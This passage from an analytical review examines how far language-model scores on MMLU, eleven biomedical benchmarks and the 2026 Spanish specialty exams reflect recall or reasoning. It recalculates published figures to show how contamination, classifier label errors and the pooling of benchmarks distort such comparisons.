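| MMLU-Pro | 62.9% | 85.2% | 22.3 | 60% |
| MedQA | 86.4% | 93.1% | 6.7 | 49% |

Written reasoning added far more points in mathematics than on the medical exam, MedQA, which matches the 2024 pattern. But the model already got most of the MedQA questions right, so it had little room to improve. Written reasoning removed about half of its errors there and about two thirds in mathematics, a much smaller difference than the one in points. A small gain in points can therefore come from a high starting score or from a lack of questions that need reasoning.

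Wang and Wei also tested which parts of the written reasoning were useful. In the setup that reached 84.2%, shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%. Shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6%, still well above the 49.9% for direct answers. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no gain, so relevant vocabulary alone wasn't enough. The model that answered seems to have relied largely on useful words and short phrases, and much less on the order of the argument.

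The questions may still have required reasoning, because the experiment tested how a model uses reasoning that already exists, not how hard that reasoning was to produce. If a model works out that a force is 12 newtons, the "12" is still there after someone shuffles the words.

On the original MMLU, the gain from written reasoning is still small. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports results for a small model built on Qwen3-4B and trained to answer with or without written reasoning. The model scored 78.4% with reasoning and 75.6% without, a gain of 2.8 points. On the science and mathematics subjects, it gained 4.3 points, from 86.7% to 91.0%. If those subjects make up about 22% of the test, as Paquin and Jain counted, the other subjects gained about 2.4 points. Science and mathematics still gained more, but their lead was much smaller than that of equals-sign questions in 2024.

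This may be partly because switching reasoning off doesn't always produce a direct answer. With reasoning off, the model in *Path-Lock Expert* still wrote much more than a single letter, and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that open models still produced words typical of a model checking its own work. In *HRBench* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 54.5% on GPQA with reasoning on and 53.0% with it off. But it wrote about 3,100 tokens (words or word fragments) per question with reasoning off and about 15,900 with it on, so this is a comparison of long reasoning with very long reasoning.

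The 2024 pattern therefore seems to hold broadly, with mathematics gaining the most and the original MMLU gaining little. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained on worked reasoning with models trained on ordinary answers, and similarly found the largest benefits on mathematical and open-ended tasks. But none of these newer comparisons sorted MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared, so they neither confirm nor update the 95% figure.

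Developers could settle much of this with data they already have. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open models, gives benchmark results at three levels of reasoning, including none. Publishing those results question by question would show which questions the models answer better with reasoning. The report discusses MMLU-Pro and GPQA under the heading of knowledge, and mathematics and code in a separate paragraph on reasoning.

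### How much of MMLU models may have seen

Contamination can also distort a comparison between direct answers and written reasoning. A model that has memorised the answer to a question can give it at once, so written reasoning doesn't improve the result and the question appears to test recall. Sprague and colleagues acknowledged this risk, but noted that they had included small models, which can memorise less, and some recent datasets.

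Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure how much of MMLU is exposed online. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for the first 150 characters of each. They flagged a question as contaminated if the top five search excerpts contained both more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall, ranging from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and mathematics.

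The scan shows that these questions are easy to find online, as expected, since they came from free online sources. It can't show that any model trained on them. It could also miss reworded questions and pages that the search engine didn't return. A short answer such as a number might appear in the excerpts by chance.

The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions about single subjects. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, is six questions out of nine, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 30% to 93%. The overall 13.8% isn't an estimate for MMLU as a whole, because the researchers took the same number of questions from every subject, even though medical genetics has 100 questions in the test and the miscellaneous section has 783.

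Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores. They calculated this by multiplying an accuracy of 74% by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate depends on that factor. They didn't compare models' accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

The researchers tested six models directly on another 100 questions, which GPT-4o had reworded. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new wording described key terms indirectly. This is consistent with the models relying partly on familiar wording, but the rewording may also have made some questions harder or introduced mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which looks like a technical fault. In a third test, the researchers hid either a word in the question or one entire wrong option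 and had the models supply the missing text. They counted 72.5% of the questions as memorised on this basis, but a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

Even a contamination rate of 13.8% could hide a good part of the gain from written reasoning. Suppose a model answered all the flagged questions from memory, and written reasoning would otherwise have raised its accuracy on them by 20 points. Contamination would then have hidden about 2.8 points of gain across the benchmark, compared with GPT-4o's total gain of about 4 points on MMLU.

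## Eleven biomedical benchmarks, sorted by question type

Researchers can also read the questions and sort them by what they seem to demand, instead of comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning. Sorting thousands of questions by hand is slow, so in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to do it. They ran it on 12,609 questions from eleven biomedical benchmarks and reported that only 32.8% need reasoning over several steps, and that models do worse on those questions than on the rest. Most of the questions probably test recall, although 32.8% is a rough figure. The difference in accuracy comes mainly from pooling easier benchmarks with a very hard one.

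### How the classifier learned to sort questions

The program is a classifier that estimates the probability that answering a question takes reasoning. Thapa and colleagues built it from PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text. They trained it on MedXpertQA, a benchmark of hard medical questions that already had labels. Of its 2,450 text questions, 1,861 were labeled "reasoning" and 589 were labeled "understanding", which here roughly means recall.

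One recall question in the paper asks which element causes blind staggers, a livestock disease. One reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with narrow pupils, and the test-taker has to choose a treatment. The question doesn't mention poison, so the test-taker has to infer from the farm machinery and the symptoms that the man has probably absorbed a pesticide, and then recall that atropine and pralidoxime are the antidotes.

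The researchers kept 100 MedXpertQA questions out of training, 50 with each label, and the classifier agreed with the label on 81 of them. Two medically trained members of the team sorted the same questions by hand. They agreed with each other on 82, and their labels matched MedXpertQA's on 79. The classifier was therefore about as consistent as the two people, though they disagreed about whether a question needed reasoning in nearly one case in five.

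| Benchmark | Questions | Labelled as reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, four options | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedBullets, five options | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA (US exam) | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| New England Journal of Medicine questions | 603 | 45.4% |
| Lancet questions | 412 | 31.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and medicine) | 147 | 21.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (biology and health) | 1,535 | 11.7% |
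| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| GPQA (biology and health) | 390 | 3.8% |
| All eleven | 12,609 | 32.8% |

The overall share of reasoning questions depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose. MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, supplies a third of the questions. The two MedBullets rows contain the same 308 questions, once with four options and once with five. If every benchmark counted equally, and MedBullets only once, the share would be 35.9%. That is close to the published figure, but largely by luck, since the individual shares range from 3.8% to 97.7%.

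Anyone interpreting a score should therefore use that benchmark's recall share. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models and found top scores of 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. Even if all its errors were on reasoning questions, the top MedQA model would still have answered about 92% of those questions correctly. A model could reach the top MedMCQA score with every reasoning question wrong.

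### What the labels measure

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, had GPT-4o label each question, giving it the correct answer and an explanation. Medical experts then reviewed 490 of the text questions and found 28 wrong labels, or 5.7%. Thapa and colleagues' annotators disagreed with 21% of MedXpertQA's labels. The difference may be partly because reviewers tend to accept a plausible label when they see one, while the annotators had to choose their own. *MediQAl* (2025), a benchmark of French medical questions, uses GPT-4o in the same way, with a manual check of ten questions per subject.

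Zuo and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider how much information a question contains, along with how many reasoning steps it takes and how complex they are. This probably made long questions more likely to get the reasoning label, and the classifier learned from those labels. In its training data, reasoning questions average 115 words and recall questions 64. A formula based only on word count agrees with the labels 72% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on this test and the classifier scores 81%, so word count alone is enough to get 22 of the classifier's 31 points above chance. The human annotators, by contrast, were told to ignore length.

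Length is misleading when a long case ends in a simple question. One case describes a 47-year-old woman with three weeks of thirst and frequent urination, and lists her medicines, smoking habits, vital signs and six blood results. The question is which screening test for kidney disease is best for her. Someone who knows that doctors screen people with diabetes by measuring albumin and creatinine in the urine can ignore most of the case. An annotator labelled the question as recall, but the classifier labelled it as reasoning. The classifier also labelled some reasoning questions as recall, including a short one about how the upper arm bone moves in a baseball pitcher's shoulder.

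The classifier does more than detect patients. It labelled only 65.4% of MedQA as reasoning, although 98% of the American questions that Jin and colleagues sampled described a patient. It also sorted questions more accurately than much larger models. When Thapa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it matched MedXpertQA's labels only 62% of the time, even though GPT-4o had produced those labels. This is probably because Zuo and colleagues had used different instructions and supplied the explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 72%, no better than counting words.

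The labels are least convincing on benchmarks that don't consist of patient cases. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the GPQA questions as recall, leaving only 15 of 390 as reasoning. That seems implausibly few for a benchmark that specialists designed to resist web searches. The classifier's training examples of reasoning were mostly descriptions of patients, so it may have mislabelled genetics problems that don't involve a patient as short factual questions.

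There is a similar doubt about PubMedQA. Its questions come from research papers, and testers usually give the model the paper's abstract to read, so a right answer depends more on interpreting the abstract than on recall. But even if every question in GPQA and PubMedQA needed reasoning, the overall share of reasoning questions would rise only from 32.8% to 43.4%.

### How classifier errors change the share

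A classifier that mislabels questions in both directions can still get the overall share of each type right, but only if the mistakes cancel out. Checking this requires knowing how often it mislabels each type. Thapa and colleagues print a table of the classifier's results on the 100 test questions, with 37 and 13 in the top row and 6 and 44 in the bottom row, but the table's axes appear to be swapped.

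The axis labels appear to be swapped in the table that compares the classifier with MedXpertQA's own labels. The table shows a split of 50 recall and 50 reasoning questions for the classifier and 43 and 57 for MedXpertQA, but the researchers had picked 50 questions with each MedXpertQA label. A second table, which compares the classifier with human annotators on the same questions, also has totals of 43 and 57, but attributes them to the annotators. Only the classifier is in both tables, so 43 and 57 should be its totals. If so, it labelled 13 of the 50 recall questions (26%) as reasoning and 6 of the 50 reasoning questions (12%) as recall.

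If p is the true share of reasoning questions, these error rates imply

observed share = 0.88 × p + 0.26 × (1 − p)

Setting the observed share to 0.328 gives a true share, p, of about 0.11. In a pool of 1,000 questions, 110 would need reasoning, and the classifier would find 97 of them. It would also mislabel 231 of the 890 recall questions, so most of the 328 questions it labelled as reasoning would be recall questions. With the axes as printed, the same calculation gives a true share of about 30%, so the apparent mix-up of the axes greatly affects the estimate.

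That doesn't make 11% the better estimate. The 26% error rate comes from just 50 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, and at about 33% the formula would leave no reasoning questions. The researchers may also have used different thresholds for the main run and the error table. A diagram of the main run gives a threshold of 0.75, so a question counted as reasoning only if the classifier put the probability at 75% or more. The paper doesn't give the threshold for the error table. On MedXpertQA, the main run labelled 1,673 questions as reasoning, compared with 1,861 in the original labels, although the classifier had trained on most of them. This suggests that the stricter threshold missed more reasoning questions and let in fewer recall questions than the error table implies.

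A second check is more useful here because it used only questions from the benchmarks other than MedXpertQA. Medical experts sorted 50 questions that the classifier had labelled as reasoning and 50 that it had labelled as recall, without seeing its labels. Their labels matched the classifier's on 85. The paper doesn't report how the 15 disagreements were divided between the two groups. The classifier labelled 24.3% of all questions outside MedXpertQA as reasoning. If all 15 disagreements were about questions it labelled as reasoning, the corrected share would be 17%. If all 15 were about questions it labelled as recall, the share would be 47%, because it labelled about three times as many questions as recall than as reasoning. An even split would give 32%.

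Adding back MedXpertQA with its original labels widens the possible range for the whole pool to between 28% and 53%, before allowing for the small sample. Most of the 12,609 questions therefore probably test recall, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' figure of 61.1% for three Korean benchmarks. The evidence is much stronger for MedMCQA, where the classifier found very few reasoning questions, than for the whole pool. In MedQA and MedBullets, recall questions are probably not the majority.

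### How pooling creates a gap in accuracy

The paper's evidence that models do worse on reasoning questions comes from comparing pooled scores. GPT-4o got 73.0% of all recall questions right and 58.5% of all reasoning questions, a gap of 14.5 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, got 77.0% and 68.9%. Every model in the paper's main comparison scored lower on reasoning questions than on recall questions.

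Pooling benchmarks can produce such a gap even when question type makes no difference. Suppose an easy benchmark has 900 recall questions and 100 reasoning questions, and a hard one has 100 recall questions and 900 reasoning questions. A model gets 80% of both types right on the easy benchmark and 30% of both types right on the hard one. Across the two benchmarks, it gets 750 of 1,000 recall questions right but only 350 of 1,000 reasoning questions. This 40-point gap is a composition effect, which arises here because most of the recall questions come from the easy benchmark and most of the reasoning questions come from the hard one.

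MedXpertQA is the hard benchmark among the eleven. It supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the recall questions, and GPT-4o does badly on both types, scoring 25.8% on reasoning and 27.7% on recall. To make the benchmark hard, Zuo and colleagues gave each text question ten options and removed any question that one of three small models could answer correctly four times in a row. They kept questions that GPT-4o and all the other models in their filter got wrong.

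The tables in the paper's appendix give each model's accuracy by benchmark and question type, so the gap can be recalculated. The last column below and the averages that follow are new calculations from those tables, and Thapa and colleagues do not report them.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o on recall | GPT-4o on reasoning | Recall minus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, five options | 100.0% | 73.4% | 26.6 |
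| GPQA | 69.9% | 46.7% | 23.2 |
| MedBullets, four options | 100.0% | 77.4% | 22.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.8% | 3.1% | 4.7 |
| MedQA | 91.1% | 86.9% | 4.2 |
| MedMCQA | 77.9% | 74.8% | 3.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 27.7% | 25.8% | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7% | 88.8% | −7.1 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 74.2% | 83.9% | −9.7 |
| Lancet | 73.3% | 83.2% | −9.9 |
| PubMedQA | 77.0% | 88.1% | −11.1 |

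Without MedXpertQA, GPT-4o gets 80.6% of the reasoning questions right and 77.5% of the recall questions, so the gap reverses. A fairer method keeps all eleven benchmarks but compares the two question types only within each one. The average of the gaps in the last column, weighted by each benchmark's number of questions, is 1.3 points instead of 14.5.

Even the 1.3 points depend on a few questions. The three largest gaps come from MedBullets, which has only 7 recall questions, and GPQA, which has only 15 reasoning questions. DeepSeek-R1 got one of those 15 right, which gives it a gap of 65.8 points on GPQA. Leaving out both benchmarks changes GPT-4o's average gap to −0.7 points, meaning it does slightly better on reasoning questions.

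The gap between recall and reasoning scores also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. If the recall questions had come from the eleven benchmarks in the same proportions as the reasoning questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 62.7% on them, 4.2 points more than on reasoning. But this method gives MedBullets' 7 recall questions the weight of 301, and does so twice. Without MedBullets, the gap is again less than a point.

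The same thing happens with other models, including HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the medical model behind the paper's best-known pair of figures, 56.9% and 44.8%.

| Model | Published gap | Recall, without MedXpertQA | Reasoning, without MedXpertQA | Average gap within benchmarks | Same, without MedBullets and GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 77.5% | 80.6% | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| o4-mini | 8.1 | 81.2% | 85.9% | 0.3 | −0.7 |
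| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.0 | 79.1% | 83.6% | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 12.1 | 61.1% | 64.0% | −3.9 | −5.0 |

For three of the four models, multiplying the appendix figures by the number of questions reproduces the published totals to within about a tenth of a point. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 77.6% and 69.3% rather than the published 77.0% and 68.9%, a small mismatch that doesn't affect the conclusion.

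A breakdown in the appendix also supports this. Thapa and colleagues trained their own model, BioMed-R1-8B, and reported its scores separately for benchmarks similar to its training data. Judging from the numbers, these are MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. On those three, the model got 70.0% of recall questions and 72.0% of reasoning questions right. On the remaining benchmarks, which include MedXpertQA, it got 53.3% of recall questions and 39.3% of reasoning questions right.

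### Could bad labels be hiding a real gap?

Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy but argue they still reveal consistent differences. Noisy labels tend to shrink a real gap because they put some questions in the wrong group. The near-zero gaps within benchmarks could therefore understate a real difference.

The outside check found 15 wrong labels in two groups of 50 questions, so the two groups' error rates add up to 30%. If the mislabelled questions were otherwise typical of their true type, the measured gap would be 70% of the real one, however the errors were divided between the groups. GPT-4o's measured gap of 1.3 points would then correspond to a real gap of about 1.8. The labels would have to be little better than random to shrink a gap of 14.5 points to 1.3. They may be that bad on GPQA, but the experts' agreement makes this unlikely for the benchmarks as a whole.

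MedXpertQA's original labels make the classifier unnecessary. Every question in the benchmark went through the same filters, and the direction of the gap between reasoning and recall scores varies from model to model. Using the original labels, Zuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 30.6% on reasoning and 29.5% on recall. OpenAI's o1 scored 46.2% and 39.7%, though on a sample of only a tenth of the questions. Some other models did worse on reasoning, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 19.9% on reasoning and 25.8% on recall. People preparing for medical licensing exams also did worse on reasoning, by about 4 points.

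Comparing whole benchmarks also doesn't show whether reasoning questions are harder. In *From Small to Large*, every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. MedBullets has a larger share of reasoning questions, so this result is consistent with those questions being harder. But questions about obscure facts can be harder than a typical patient case. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 84.2% on MedBullets and only 75.5% on MedMCQA, which is nearly all recall.

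### Written answers, misleading hints and newer models

The strongest evidence for a real gap comes from questions without answer options. Thapa and colleagues tested several models on BioASQ-QA, a set of biomedical questions that mostly ask for facts, and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. Qwen3-235B got 72.8% of the recall questions right and 45.4% of the reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B got 70.4% and 40.8%. Pooling benchmarks can't explain these gaps of about 27 and 30 points, because both are within a single benchmark.

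These results rest on a small number of reasoning questions, about 130 as the percentages suggest. Those questions may also have had longer answers that were harder for GPT-4o to match with the answer key. Still, models that have to produce an answer can't eliminate options or guess between the last two, so this format may reveal a weakness that multiple-choice scores don't show. The paper also combines BioASQ-QA with MedCaseReasoning, a set of diagnostic cases, and reports an even larger gap. The combined figure has the same problem as the eleven-benchmark pool, because nearly all the recall questions come from BioASQ-QA and most of the reasoning questions come from MedCaseReasoning, which is harder.

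Another experiment tested whether models could recover from a wrong initial answer. The researchers began each model's response with words such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option and an expression of doubt, and let the model continue. The accuracy of MedReason-8B, a small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and when it failed, it usually repeated the wrong option. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.3%.

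Thapa and colleagues write that most models lost more accuracy on reasoning questions, but this depends on how the loss is measured. MedReason-8B lost 59% of its correct answers on reasoning questions and 49% on recall questions. In percentage points, it lost slightly more on recall (26.8 against 24.4) because its recall score started higher. GPT-4o lost less on reasoning than on recall by either measure. The results are also pooled across benchmarks, and a model with low confidence in its answer to a hard MedXpertQA question may be easier to mislead, whatever the question type.

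The training experiments modestly support the labels. The researchers took a small model already trained on medical reasoning and trained it on 7,627 more hard questions, all labelled as reasoning, with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.1% on reasoning questions and stayed at 60.5% on recall questions. Training on hard recall questions did not improve accuracy on either type. These results are consistent with the classifier having found a real difference, though 2 points is not much more than the margin of error. When the researchers used the same reasoning questions for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, recall improved more than reasoning (3.1 points against 1.9).

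For the strongest models, the scores in Thapa and colleagues' 2025 preprint don't support its suggestion that most of the progress on these benchmarks came from better recall. Between GPT-4o and o4-mini, accuracy rose by 10.4 points on reasoning questions and 4.0 on recall questions. Later results on MedXpertQA also show gains on reasoning at least as large as those on recall. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 26.3 points on reasoning questions and 25.3 on recall. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) put the gains at 34 points on reasoning and 26 on recall.

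The evidence that models do worse on reasoning questions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that most questions test recall. On multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, GPT-4o and o4-mini do about equally well on recall and reasoning. There may still be a large gap when models write their own answers, but the only evidence for it comes from BioASQ-QA's small set of reasoning questions.

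## Spanish specialty exams and which questions models find easy

Researchers can also study an exam by recording which questions test-takers get right, without first deciding what each question demands. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues did this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in JMIR Medical Education in October 2026. They used the exams that Spain held in January 2026 for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Every model they tested got the same four-fifths of the questions right, including many that most human candidates got wrong.

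Each question has four options. Candidates gain three points for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer. The researchers gave 839 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They ran each of these six setups once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that cast the model as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations.

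GPT-5.2 at high effort with the plain prompt did best, answering 795 questions correctly (94.8%). Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 85.2% with the plain prompt. The average candidate got 65.3% in medicine, 61.3% in pharmacy and 55.9% in nursing.

The medicine questions were probably too new for the models to have memorised. *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on them two days after their public release. But earlier exams cover many of the same topics, and the models may have trained on those. The paper's team overlaps with that of the four-exam study, and Healthcademia, a company with its own educational chatbot, funded both. Its chatbot scored 80.4% on the four exams, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

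### Questions that every model answers

For 828 of the questions, the researchers had both the candidates' results and an answer from every configuration. All 12 configurations got the same 668 of these right (80.7%). At least one configuration missed each of the other 160, including 10 that all 12 missed.

The 668 questions add the same 80.7 points to every configuration's headline score, so they can't show which one is better. Removing them makes the gap between two configurations look much larger.

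| Questions | GPT-5.2, high effort, plain prompt | Claude Opus 4.5, expert prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 828 | 794 right (95.9%) | 781 right (94.3%) | 1.6 |
| The remaining 160 | 126 right (78.8%) | 113 right (70.6%) | 8.1 |

The second gap is five times as large, but the evidence for it is no stronger, because both rows reflect the same difference of 13 right answers and the margin of error grows with the gap.

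GPT-5.2's 13-answer lead over Claude is stronger evidence of a real difference the more their mistakes overlap. GPT-5.2 missed 34 questions and Claude missed 47, including the 10 that every configuration missed. If those 10 were the only ones both missed, GPT-5.2 alone was right on 37 questions and Claude alone on 24, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. If Claude missed all 34 questions that GPT-5.2 missed, GPT-5.2 alone was right on 13 and Claude alone on none, which would be very unlikely by chance.

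Results for each question could settle this where the totals can't, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them. It also finds that many of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions no longer challenge a group of 72 newer models, so the Spanish exams are not unusual in this respect.

The share of questions that every model answers correctly also depends on which models are tested. Claude Haiku made nearly a third of all the mistakes. When García-Hidalgo and colleagues tried other selections from the 12 configurations, this share rose to as much as 92.9%.

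Some of the 160 questions were hard because the models couldn't see a picture, not because of the knowledge or reasoning they required. In the nursing and pharmacy exams, the researchers sent the models only the text of questions that came with a picture. The models got 71.2% of these right, compared with 95.1% of the other questions in those exams. The 828 questions leave out 11 others, ten of which were nursing questions with missing pictures. GPT-5.2 at high effort got only one of those 11 right, so it scored 95.9% on the 828 questions and 94.8% with the 11 included.

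Questions that every model gets right may still be useful if testers look at how the models solved them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of that from assuming that every new model would match the average earlier one. The method was less reliable over a longer period, failing to beat this assumption in four of ten half-year tests in mathematics and science.

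### Hard for people, easy for models

García-Hidalgo and colleagues measured a question's difficulty for people by the share of candidates who got it right, leaving out those who skipped it. For models, they used the share of the 12 configurations that got it right. They then ranked the questions by each measure and compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40, ranging from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology.

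Questions that were harder for people were usually harder for models too, but there were many exceptions. On the 10% of questions that candidates found hardest, the model configurations still averaged 72%. On 147 questions, all 12 configurations were right but fewer than half of the candidates were. No question was answered correctly by at least 80% of candidates but by fewer than half of the configurations.

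High scores weaken such a correlation on their own. The 668 questions that every configuration answered are all tied for easiest, although candidates found some of them much harder than others. To see whether this could explain the 0.40, the researchers simulated what would happen if people and models found the same questions hard and the models were simply better. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

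P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The researchers set each β from the candidates' results. They then gave all the models the same advantage in ability, just large enough to reproduce their actual average score.

Suppose the advantage is 3, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 20. The formula then gives a model a 93% chance of getting a question right if 40% of candidates do, and an 83% chance if only 20% do. If 12 such models make their mistakes independently, the chance that they all get the question right is about 42% in the first case and 11% in the second. So on hard questions, at least one model should be wrong fairly often.

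In the simulation, the correlation averaged 0.63, and none of the 2,000 runs produced one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates miss and every configuration gets right, far fewer than the actual 147. It predicted no questions that are easy for people and hard for models, so the lack of such questions is not evidence that people and models differ.

Part of the shortfall could arise because the 12 configurations are only four language models under different settings, and each model probably repeats many of its mistakes across settings. The Rasch model treats test-takers' mistakes as independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. If each test-taker independently had a 93% chance of answering a question correctly, all 12 would be right about 42% of the time, but a group of four would all be right about 75% of the time. Repeated mistakes would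 therefore make perfect results on hard questions more common than the simulation predicts, even if people and models found the same questions hard.

A study with more models also found a weak match between what models and people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to predict how hard questions from medical, English and college admission exams were for people. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real results, and 0.13 on the medical exam. Difficulty calculated from the models' own mistakes on the questions matched human difficulty even less well.

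The Rasch model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can also differ systematically in which questions are easier for them, and models and people probably differ in this way too. For example, a candidate may have forgotten a rare drug interaction they read about once, years ago, while the same fact may have appeared many times in a model's training data.

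Candidates may also share a mistaken belief. On another set of 147 questions, which partly overlaps with the first, the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. On average, 24.4% of candidates got these questions right, compared with 79.5% of the configurations. When models made mistakes, they chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if they had picked among the wrong options in the same proportions as candidates did.

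The models could also have used cues such as the length of an option to pick the right answer without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6% on these exams, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the models did only slightly better on questions answerable from such cues (93.2% against 91.7%), and human candidates also found those questions easier. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found no clear sign that the models relied on the cues.

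García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration once, on exams from a single year, and did not test for contamination. Their simulation rules out one account of a shared order of difficulty, but it does not prove that people and models use different abilities. They caution against treating a model's score as equivalent evidence of human competence, and add that their results do not measure clinical performance or make the exams invalid for human candidates.

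### Whether recall is the easy part

García-Hidalgo and colleagues have weak evidence on whether the questions every model answers correctly are mostly recall questions. They had Claude Opus label the explanations GPT-5.2 gave for 238 of its correct answers. Opus labelled 59.2% as factual recall and 35.3% as clinical reasoning. The reasoning label was most common in medicine (62%) and least common in pharmacy (20%). GPT-5.2 scored highest on these two exams, with 99.5% and 97.1%, so its scores did not simply rise with the share of recall.

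Claude Opus also labelled 253 wrong answers from four configurations, attributing 39.1% to gaps in knowledge and 26.9% to errors in reasoning. No clinician checked any of these labels, and Claude Sonnet's labels for the mistakes agreed with them only moderately. Still, the labels don't support the idea that models fail mainly on questions that need more than recall.

In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to test different kinds of thinking on the same material. They took recommended practices from a book on teaching, the US dietary guidelines and a guide to recovering from a stroke. For each practice, a language model wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow it, then turned each scenario into four multiple-choice questions, one for each of the first four levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Eight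 models answered 2,400 questions in each field, giving only the letter of their answer. The table shows the models' average accuracy, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Level | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 62.0% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Understand | 56.0% | 56.3% | 73.1% |
| Apply | 48.5% | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Analyse | 74.1% | 58.5% | 81.0% |

In teaching and caregiving, the models on average did much better on "analyse" questions than on "remember" questions. In diet, they did 8.5 points worse on "analyse" questions. But in teaching, Llama 3.3 scored higher on "remember" questions, and Mixtral scored close to chance at every level.

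The "remember" questions test more than memory, though. In one scenario, a lecturer asks 155 political science students to predict the outcome of current events, but struggles to return to all the predictions later. In the "remember" version, test-takers must identify which practice the scenario violates. They can work out the correct option, "Maximize the learning benefits of predictions", from the scenario, or notice that no other option mentions predictions.

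The "analyse" version keeps the same scenario and right answer but adds an advantage and a drawback to each option. For example, a vague option about improving learning without more grading now includes retrieval questions, which makes that option easier to rule out. Such detail may explain why "analyse" questions were easier in two fields. The levels differ mainly in how the questions are worded, so the results are weak evidence about recall and reasoning themselves.

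Other questions were hard because they were faulty. The models scored below chance on five of the 55 dietary practices. Reviewers found that these included advice on pregnancy and breastfeeding, which the language model had often paired with scenarios about men.

### Easy questions and recall questions

Even a question that clearly tests recall can be hard. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) studied the US medical licensing exam and the certifying exam for physician assistants, using records of how many candidates got each question right. They gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of questions with their measured difficulty and asked it to describe how the harder ones differed from the easier ones. Long questions were not consistently harder, but one group of fairly hard questions on the physician assistants' exam depended on a single uncommon fact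 that the case didn't supply.

In one of these, a woman asks for a copper coil, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. Her history includes a blood clot, an ectopic pregnancy, chlamydia and Wilson disease, and the candidate must say which condition rules the device out. It is Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body. The other conditions are more familiar warning signs in reproductive health, so a candidate who doesn't know the rule can easily choose one of them. Someone who knows what Wilson disease does could work out the answer, and for that person it would be a reasoning question.

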